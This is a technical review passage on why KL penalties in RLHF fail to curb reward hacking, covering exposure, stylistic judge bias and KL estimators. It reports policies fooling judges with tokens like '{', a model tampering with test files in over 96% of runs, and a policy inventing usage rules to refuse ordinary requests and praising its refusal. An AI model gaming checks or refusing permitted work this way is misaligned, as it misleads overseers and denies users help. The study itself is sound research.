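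The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest base rate in two, but in five runs it had neither.

The 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the false-positive rate alone ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. It was much better at identifying which patterns would be exploited than which would be exploited first.

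Six further runs separated the two factors more clearly. Each run started from its own policy, with only two patterns added to 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose pairs of patterns for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and recorded its predictions before training. The table gives the range over two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Base rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
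|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes |
| | Bare claim of correctness | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bare claim of correctness | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes |
| | Fake system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

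Exposure correctly predicted which feature the policy would exploit first in all six runs. In the last pair, the policy first exploited the pattern that required more KL divergence. In the first of that pair's two runs, this pattern required about 4.3 nats, compared with 4.0 for the other. The feature that requires the least KL divergence therefore isn't always the first to spread, even when two features are about equally rare.

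In four other runs, the team blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

### KL cost and waiting time

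Before fine-tuning added the 14 patterns, they accounted for 19 of 174,760 responses combined. Lyu and colleagues don't report KL, but the formula gives about 9.1 nats for a policy that always wrote one of the 14. For a policy that always wrote a pattern with a base rate of 4%, it gives about 3.2 nats. A base rate nearly 370 times as high therefore lowers the KL by a factor of less than three.

When training started from a policy without added patterns, no exploitation followed within 300 steps. There was no KL penalty, so the 9.1 nats can't have prevented it. Even if a judge had accepted all of these responses, the starting exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs became exploited from a starting exposure below 1.92.

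Waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving a pattern's base rate about doubled the wait. By contrast, halving the base rate adds only 0.69 nats to the KL divergence needed to make a pattern universal. Extending the team's fitted line to an exposure of 0.03 gives a wait of about 10,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it may explain why 300 steps were too few.

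A policy can find such patterns without anyone adding them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) first noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL rose sharply. On five sets of questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% to 91% of the time.

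The reference model probably often starts an answer with such a phrase, but it must rarely stop there. A policy that continues with a normal answer after the opener avoids the KL divergence that comes from stopping, so the surge in this run is a poor guide to how much divergence a stylistic opener adds.

### Judges that were hard to fool

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier, a judge fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was more accurate than the original on the policy's own answers (97.9% vs. 93.3%), but it accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

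xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems. No policy exploited it in six runs. Newer judges were mostly robust, but one had a glaring gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems but accepted "{" on 84.7%.

As a judge, Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and no other pattern. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against this judge because even the highest base rates they had measured for those two patterns would have given an exposure below 0.17. A judge that rarely accepts a pattern can therefore prevent this kind of exploitation even when the policy often produces the pattern.

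### Why hard prompts mattered

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, which it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets.

GRPO explains much of the difference. From each answer's reward, it subtracts the average for the eight answers to that prompt, then divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of answers, an accepted one receives an advantage of about

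√[7(1 − q)/(8q)]

On hard problems, the judges initially accepted about a fifth of responses, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, which gives an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. A pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's average answer, which is much harder when most answers are correct. The two sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

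The same normalization could amplify a small stylistic bonus. If eight answers would otherwise tie and only one has a favored opener, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, whether the bonus is 0.01 points or a full point. Exact ties are unlikely with a reward model, but a judge with a coarse scale could easily produce them.

### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not necessarily which one it exploits at the end of training. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less exposed pattern had the higher false-positive rate, that pattern later replaced the more exposed one, passing the exploitation threshold 10, 20 and 130 steps after it. In the fourth run, the less exposed pattern disappeared from the policy's output before this could happen.

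Once most responses in each group use one pattern, that pattern's acceptance rate becomes the average that other patterns must exceed. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, if the policy still sometimes writes it. The base rate strongly influences which exploit appears first, and the judge's preference matters more later.

A KL penalty could change that outcome. In the first run with "{" and "Thought process:", the false-positive rate was 69% for "{" and 86% for "Thought process:", but "{" had nearly four times the base rate. If each pattern earned its average reward on every prompt, and training did not rescale the rewards, the optimal policy would write "{" more often than "Thought process:" at any KL coefficient β above about 0.13. The penalty would preserve the more common pattern's advantage but would not prevent exploitation.

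### Words, tone, self-praise and format

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, a training environment that rewards preferences closer to ordinary stylistic bias. One judge scores a response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 points if the response has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions (HealthBench) and instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct).

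They dated the onset of exploitation to when the feature was common among top-scoring responses and the average bonus had reached about 0.1 points, so roughly a fifth of all responses were earning the bonus. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the feature related to good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses scoring above 0.5 on the rubric than in the rest.

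| Task | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that were about equally common in good and bad answers spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, spread late. This fits the covariance result for penalized policies, since a bonus is less effective when the responses that earn it are otherwise worse.

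Rarity could also contribute to the delay, so six runs can't establish how much of it comes from this association. In two more settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to find in time, but they didn't test this by raising the base rates.

Exploitation started earlier when the bonus was larger. For particular words on HealthBench, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 points, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. But bonus size made little difference to how quickly the format spread once the policy had found it. Going from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps at every bonus size. Even when asked directly for this format, the starting model produced it correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

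The bonuses also lowered quality. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the tone bonus the score reached only 43.2, and with the self-praise bonus it fell to 36.1.

The CHERRL paper describes its training objective as KL-regularized but doesn't give the coefficient. Its onset times therefore can't show how much the KL penalty delayed any feature, or whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the exploitation.

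### How far this applies to ordinary style

A compliment can precede a good answer, while a lone "{" replaces the answer. The compliment is therefore easier to adopt in one respect, because it only has to raise the score, whereas the judge must accept "{" more often than a real attempt at the problem. However, an accepted "{" receives full marks, and a compliment may add a small fraction of a point. Exposure would need to account for the size of this bonus before it could be used to rank stylistic features.

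Fine-tuning on the added patterns gave the policy habits that it would otherwise almost never have shown, but many stylistic features appear without such fine-tuning. From the first training step, an opener with a base rate of 10% would appear more than twice as often as a pattern with a base rate of 4%. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why rare exploits stay hidden than about whether common ones will spread.

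CHERRL's features are realistic, but a clean bonus worth half the rubric's full range is much easier to learn from than a faint preference mixed with judgments of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues instead left the judge's own errors as they were, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, exploitation was already well under way at the first measurement. The three frontier models on the team's reference panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit at first, and 65% late in training. The mix of errors barely changed, as the judge kept giving credit for partly met criteria, unstated claims and answers that were merely on topic. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

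These errors show that a policy can exploit a judge's natural errors under a small KL penalty without any single pattern taking over. During training, it can pick up many common, modestly rewarded habits at once, which makes the exploitation harder to notice than if it answered every question with "{". The errors are about content, so they don't measure how much a judge favors emoji or compliments.

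Matched-pair tests measure how much a judge favors a habit, but which habits spread first also depends on how often the starting policy already produces them. Lyu and colleagues estimated these base rates from only 4,000 responses per starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of what one of their training runs generates. That was enough to find every pattern common enough to become the first exploit. A developer could count openers, headers and emoji in the same way before training begins.

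## What happened in training runs that varied or recorded KL

The odds rule implies that a small β does little to hold back a common feature that the judge rewards. A direct test would train the same starting policy against the same judge at several values of β, record the total KL of each run, and count how often each trained policy used the feature. Researchers have done each part of this experiment, but apparently never all of them in the same runs.

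### Proxy and gold reward

Gao and colleagues did the best-known work of this kind in 2022, though they measured overall quality instead of features. Human judgments were too expensive to collect for so many policies, so they measured quality by the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained each policy to maximize the score of one smaller model, the proxy reward.

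As KL grew, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of KL, the team fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (A − B × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (A − B × ln d)

A and B are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and the second at d = exp(A/B − 1).

The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero KL, so it is probably inaccurate over the first nat or two, where a common opener can spread to most responses.

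Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL. They concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimization has taken place. A policy that reaches 5 nats from its reference through best-of-n sampling has been optimized much harder for the judge's preferences than one that reaches 5 nats through reinforcement learning.

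Most of the runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no KL penalty. One set varied the penalty coefficient, β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made gold reward level off earlier, but policies with the same KL had the same gold reward whatever their β, so the penalty acted like stopping training early.

At a given KL, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but no measurable gain in gold reward. That would make sense if the penalty discouraged drift that didn't raise proxy reward, while leaving low-KL ways of raising it available. The team didn't count features in the responses, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

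Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, limits how far the policy moves in each update, which slows the growth of KL even when β is zero. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and reached a similar result with a similar design. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against these smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the top score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't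 prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any weight the team tried up to 0.1.

The team used GRPO, which normalizes the scores but not the KL penalty, so a β of 0.1 is weaker in this setup than it looks. Training a model to include a feature in every answer, when the reference model includes it in 10%, adds 2.30 nats of KL divergence, or 0.23 units of penalty at β = 0.1. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a gain of 0.115 points on the nine-point scale offsets that penalty. As more answers approach the top score, the standard deviation shrinks, and an even smaller gain offsets the same penalty.

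Comparing proxy reward with gold reward also misses any stylistic preference that the two models share. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it can inherit a preference for bold text or compliments. If a policy then adopts those features, both scores rise, and the result looks like an improvement.

Liu and colleagues switched to judges that reasoned before scoring and trained a policy from Llama-3.1-8B with no KL penalty. It learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge scored these answers highly, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick. Another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the trained model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

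Aouad and colleagues tested their square-root law on a larger version of Gao and colleagues' setup. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and built up to 300,000 comparisons from them.

A law in which either the KL budget or the amount of comparison data limits the gain in quality explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The team only selected or reweighted the reference model's own responses, so the result doesn't show how responses would change if reinforcement learning were allowed the extra KL.

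### Seven values of β

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) varied β more systematically. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

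Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, as gold reward had in Gao and colleagues' runs. The least constrained policies performed best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

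A larger β therefore kept these policies away from the high KL at which their summaries deteriorated. But a win rate combines the effects of every change in a policy, so it can't show whether a policy near the peak had also gained judge-favored features that add little KL.

Length was the only simple feature the team examined. In one experiment, they added a length correction to the training objective. This changed how win rate varied with KL, but win rate still declined at high KL, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Longer summaries were therefore not the only problem.

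### Does length explain the log ratio?

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how closely a policy's drift followed the length of its summaries. They took summaries that each policy wrote for new posts and fitted

ln [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] = g × (length of y) + error

They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the log ratio that length accounts for. R² was higher for smaller models and for policies with smaller KL budgets. They hypothesized that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more heavily on simple features such as length.

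If that is right, it supports the idea that simple features take up much of a small KL budget. But the log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Even a policy that has learned slightly different word choices and has no preference for longer summaries accumulates a larger log ratio over 60 tokens than over 30.

Leaving the constant out of the equation can also make R² misleading. Suppose a policy adds an opener with a 10% base rate to every summary and otherwise copies the reference model. Every summary then has a log ratio of 2.30, whatever its length. For a line through the origin, software often computes R² from variation around zero instead of around the mean. If the summaries average 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, that R² is 40²/(40² + 10²), or 94%, so length would seem to explain nearly all of the log ratio even though the policy changed only the opener.

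Neither problem explains why R² was higher at small budgets. Suppose each token's log ratio varies independently around a small average. For small shifts, its variance is about twice that average. With the same summary lengths, the ordinary R² would be about 11% for a policy with 4 nats of KL and 27% for one with 12 nats. So accumulation alone should make R² rise with KL, but the team found that it fell.

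Either of two things could explain this. The low-KL policies may have preferred length, or the high-KL policies may have written summaries of more uniform length, which would leave length explaining less of the variation. The regression shows that length and drift are linked, but it doesn't show that changes in length produced the policies' KL divergence. Comparing the lengths of each policy's summaries with those from the reference model would test this more directly.

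### Bold text and lists under DPO and PPO

Zhang and colleagues, who used matched pairs to measure judges' preference for formatting, also trained policies and counted the formatting features in their outputs. For training, they used one of their deliberately biased reward models, which scored the bold version higher in 83% of matched pairs and the version with a list higher in 80%. The starting policy, a supervised version of Llama-3-8B, rarely used bold text.

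The team used DPO with β = 0.1 and PPO with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01. Offline DPO trained on a single batch of responses from the starting policy. Iterative DPO trained in three rounds, each on new responses from the latest policy. The table gives the share of responses with each feature. The KL columns show the minimum KL needed to move from the starting rate to the final one, calculated with the cost formula rather than measured.

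| Policy | Bold text | Minimum KL for bold text (nats) | Lists | Minimum KL for lists (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | – | 27.0% | – |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 0.06 | 44.8% | 0.07 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 0.74 | 46.9% | 0.09 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 0.93 | 55.6% | 0.18 |

Bold text became about 70 times as common under iterative DPO, which required less than 1 nat of KL divergence if the starting rate was similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't report the KL of these policies, so it isn't clear how much of the total came from formatting.

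Something other than the KL penalty probably kept bold text below 30%. At the exact optimum with β = 0.01, a bonus of only 0.1 points would raise a feature from 0.37% to about 99% of responses, but PPO reached only 22.7%. The run may have ended long before the optimum, or bold text may have earned a bonus on only some prompts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger increases under PPO and iterative DPO to online training, in which the reward model keeps scoring new responses from the current policy. This is plausible because the judge can reinforce a feature of the policy's writing only by scoring new responses that contain it. But PPO's initial KL coefficient was also a tenth of the β used for DPO, which by itself allows much more drift from the reference model.

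Iterative DPO also replaced its reference model at each round, so the penalty measured drift from the previous round's policy, not from the original one. If every round reached its optimum against the same reward model, each would multiply the odds of a feature by exp(b/β), so three rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. After the first round, before any replacement, iterative DPO had about as much formatting as offline DPO. The large increases came later, when both the fresh responses and the new reference models could have contributed.

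These policies also did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length. The win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1% with iterative DPO and to 28.8% with PPO. The benchmark doesn't correct for bold text, which GPT-4 favors, so some of this gain could come from formatting. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

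Best-of-n sampling had a much smaller effect. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already used a lot of formatting. As n increased, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Each change needs less than 0.02 nats of KL divergence. The reward model selected among whole answers that differed in many ways, and formatting decided only some of the selections.

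### Three values of β on stories and tests

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of whether a KL penalty curbs unwanted habits. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They did this on two tasks, one that measured style and one that gave the model a chance to cheat.

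The first task was to write stories from prompts posted on Reddit. The team trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on 25,000 human stories, then trained it further with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The judge compared each of the model's stories with a human one and picked the better one. To measure style, the team had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared these labels with those for human stories.

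In the main run, with β = 0.001, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten or excessively descriptive, a label that almost never applied to stories from the other methods. If 1% of the supervised model's stories were overwritten, raising that to 30% would take at least 0.78 nats of KL divergence. The penalty for that minimum would be less than 0.001 points, while beating the human story earned a full point.

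Increasing β brought the features closer to those of human stories but lowered the win rate. Even at β = 0.01, the stories resembled human ones less than stories from the team's own method did. The team also found that Llama models didn't train stably on this task without a KL penalty.

In the second task, a Qwen2.5-3B model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It wrote its solution in one file and returned a second file containing the test, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The reward depended on whether the solution passed the returned test, so the model could also earn it by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the demonstrations and tampered with the test in 10% of them.

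After reinforcement learning, the rate of tampering was above 96% at all three values of β. By the KL formula, if the supervised model tampered as often as its demonstrations did, tampering every time would require about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of up to 1. If the supervised model tampered only 1% of the time, the penalty would still be only 0.046.

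These values of β are very small. Lambert's default of 0.05 is five times the largest, and Stiennon and colleagues used up to 0.10 for summaries, though on a different reward scale. Suppose the supervised model tampers in 10% of its responses and solves the problem honestly in another 20%, so that 30% pass. Always tampering would then raise the average reward by 0.7 points, while the penalty would be only 0.23 even at β = 0.10. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, β would have to be above about 0.3, thirty times the largest value the team tried.

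The weak penalty explains why tampering could spread, but not why it replaced correct solutions. On the same assumptions, honest and tampered solutions earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in their original ratio and tampers only a third of the time. At β = 0.01, that policy scores about 0.988 after the penalty, compared with 0.977 for one that always tampers, a difference too small to guide training. Tampering works the same way on every problem, while an honest solution has to be worked out each time, so reinforcement learning probably amplified tampering faster.

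Damani and colleagues explain the penalty's failure differently. They argue that KL constrains a model token by token, whereas style and cheating are properties of the whole response, so a tampered response can reuse familiar tokens and keep KL low. KL probably was low, although they give no total. But the per-token terms add up to the KL of the whole response, so measuring KL over the whole response would give the same number. That number is small because tampering was already common in the demonstrations. If only one demonstration in a million had contained tampering, and the model had learned that rate, tampering in every response would have added 13.8 nats.

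### A discriminator trained on demonstrations

The team's alternative, VARL, uses a second model to do most of what the penalty did. This model, a discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs and keeps training alongside the policy. A response earns nothing if it fails the task's check. If it passes, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration.

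A perfect discriminator would estimate this probability as

rate in demonstrations / (rate in demonstrations + rate in policy outputs)

where each rate is how often responses of that kind appear. Suppose the discriminator can see only whether a response tampers with the test. If the policy tampers 10% of the time, like the demonstrations, a tampered response earns 0.5. If the policy always tampers, the same response earns 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Overusing the habit therefore costs about 0.41 points, roughly 18 times the largest KL penalty in the experiment.

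In the comparison with the three KL-penalized runs, VARL reduced tampering to 1%, below the rate in the demonstrations. Tampering rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognize it. The policy's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. On the story task, its win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly less than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its stories stayed more varied and more like human ones.

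One advantage of the discriminator is that it can examine the two files directly, while the KL penalty treats every change in probability alike. But when the team gave the discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. Short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone worked better.

A discriminator also can't discourage a habit that its demonstrations share. If every demonstration began with "Great question!", the discriminator would have no reason to penalize an answer for that opener. The method needs demonstrations that contain each feature at the right frequency, but many developers train their models on text from other models with the same habits.

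### Runs in which a penalty helped

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a case in which a KL penalty did prevent the worst of an exploit. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, using a slightly larger model that could see the correct answer as the judge. Without any restraint, the policy learned to fool the judge with brackets and HTML tags, and its true accuracy collapsed.

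This result may differ from Damani and colleagues' because of how rare the exploit was in each study. A model whose supervised training included tampering in 10% of examples can adopt it with little KL divergence, while few models would normally fill a math answer with stray tags. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

Ackermann and colleagues got better results than the KL penalty with their own method, which discourages solutions where a small change in the policy would sharply change the score, on the theory that judges are less accurate there. They also found that resetting the reference model during training can improve results on summarization, so replacing the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did, is not always harmful. It does let the policy drift further from where it began.

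A KL penalty can also keep training stable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared it with a bonus for varied output, using the same three Pythia model sizes and summarization task as Rafailov and colleagues. At a learning rate where the KL-penalized runs worked well, every run with the bonus soon overoptimized its reward model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the bonus failed even at a learning rate twenty times lower, and the summaries were no better than before training. The KL-penalized 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable, and its KL divergence from the reference model remained small.

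Each configuration was run only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. But the overall contrast fits the penalty's original purpose. A stable policy can still learn a judge-favored feature that adds little KL divergence, and the win rates in this experiment wouldn't reveal it.

In other cases a KL penalty changed the form of a failure without preventing it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers rewards that come from a model's own confidence instead of a judge. With one method in the paper, the policy collapsed into writing answers of the maximum length. With the penalty, it collapsed into very short answers instead, and its final accuracy was no better.

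In a preliminary comparison from June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks with or without a KL penalty, but their written reasoning showed the exploitation less often with the penalty.

### Feature rates and total KL

None of these studies reports both how often a policy used a judge-favored feature and that policy's total KL from its original reference model, and no other published study seems to either. Zhang and colleagues report the rates but not the KL. Rafailov and colleagues report the KL, but they examine only length, and they report its correlation with drift rather than how much it changed. Damani and colleagues report rates and values of β, but β is a poor substitute for KL because it doesn't measure how far a run drifted.

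A few experiments come close to measuring how much KL a judge-favored stylistic feature adds. In the silent-teacher experiment, we know the behavior and the KL limit, but silence isn't a stylistic feature. Zhao and colleagues recorded KL during their collapsed run, but the opener replaced the answer. Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict the first exploit but didn't report KL.

The claim that a stylistic feature can become nearly universal while adding only a few nats of KL is therefore based on the mathematics of KL and on measured base rates. The training runs are consistent with it, since formatting and tampering spread under small KL penalties. But nobody has yet shown how a real chat model's KL divides between such features and everything else it learned.

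## What a KL reading leaves out and which measures track features

A KL reading doesn't show which features of a policy's answers have changed, and a more precise reading wouldn't help.

### Swapping style for substance leaves KL unchanged

Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment and includes a worked example in 10%. One policy raises compliments to 90% of answers and otherwise writes like the reference model. Another does the same with worked examples. Both policies have a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the reference model.

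KL depends only on the two probabilities of each response, not on its text. If one swaps the responses around one-to-one, in the same way for both models, the sum that defines KL has the same terms in a different order. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe a wider family of measures, the f-divergences:

D(π ‖ ref) = average of f(π(y)/ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the reference model

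where f is a convex function. Choosing f(z) = z ln z gives KL. Swapping the responses leaves every measure in this family unchanged, so none of them can separate style from substance.

Averaging KL over prompts also hides how the divergence is distributed among them. The average is 2 nats whether a policy diverges by 2 nats on every prompt or by 20 nats on a tenth of prompts and not at all on the rest. But a divergence of 20 nats on a prompt is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference model gives once in 485 million attempts. Reporting KL separately for each type of prompt would reveal the difference.

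A high reading can also come from drift that earns nothing. If the reference model uses four greetings equally often and the judge scores them alike, a policy that settles on one of them adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, without raising its score. Dymetman's identity for the penalized objective leads to a way of separating out such drift. Let π\* be the optimal penalized policy with the same average score as the trained policy π. Then

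KL(π ‖ ref) = KL(π\* ‖ ref) + KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the minimum KL needed to reach the score, and the second is the excess. In the greeting example, all 1.39 nats are excess. But a compliment and a better argument both raise the score, so the first term doesn't separate their effects.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from the responses that the policy writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. For each token in a response, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then

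K1 = −ln r  K3 = r − 1 − ln r

and the estimate for a response is the sum over its tokens. Both give the right KL on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

K3 can be misleading when a feature is nearly universal. Suppose a policy writes a one-token opener in 99.9% of answers, up from 10% in the reference model. The true KL is 2.29 nats. K3 is 1.40 for an answer with the opener and 892 for an answer without it. A batch of 256 answers has about a 77% chance of containing only answers with the opener, in which case K3 gives 1.40 nats. One answer without the opener raises the batch average to 4.88. K1 gives about 2.3 nats either way.

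The penalty's effect also depends on whether the training code subtracts the KL estimate from the score as a fixed number or adds it to the loss function and differentiates it. Shah and colleagues tested both methods by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with checkable answers.

| Estimator and placement | Average effect on the update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the score | Penalizes KL as intended | Stable |
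| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the score | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Penalizes a different divergence | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty doesn't restrain the policy at any β, because its gradient averages zero. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the score performed better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was about 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. These runs had no learned judge, so they don't show which version better limits stylistic habits.

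The mathematics suggests that the choice matters a great deal for such habits. K3 in the loss is the usual form in GRPO, and Shah and colleagues show that it penalizes KL with the two models reversed, token by token. Reversed KL heavily penalizes a policy for dropping text that the reference model often writes, but it hardly penalizes adding text that the reference model rarely writes. For a feature that depends only on the first token, the best rate q under this penalty satisfies

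b/β = (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q

The table compares this rule with the odds rule for a bonus of 0.5 points and β = 0.1.

| Base rate | Best rate, K1 in the score | Best rate, K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 82% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 80% |

With K3 in the loss, a feature's rarity barely affects how common it becomes at the optimum. A very rare feature still has to appear in training samples before the bonus can reinforce it, so training may never get near the last figure. But the penalty itself no longer protects against behavior the reference model almost never shows, which is the main protection KL provides.

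### What KL does well

A finite KL rules out responses that the reference model never writes, but a policy within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the reference model could give such a response a tenth of its probability.

Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for a limit on total variation from the reference model. When a policy maximizes reward under this limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy. Moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the policy moves it all to those actions, whether or not they are exploits.

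Developers can also reasonably use KL to compare checkpoints from similar runs within one training method. In Gao and colleagues' runs, policies trained with different β had the same gold reward at the same KL. A small KL penalty can also help keep training stable. When Shah and colleagues trained models on samples from copies several updates old, a β of 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable runs, provided they used one of the two stable versions of the penalty.

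### Chi-squared penalties

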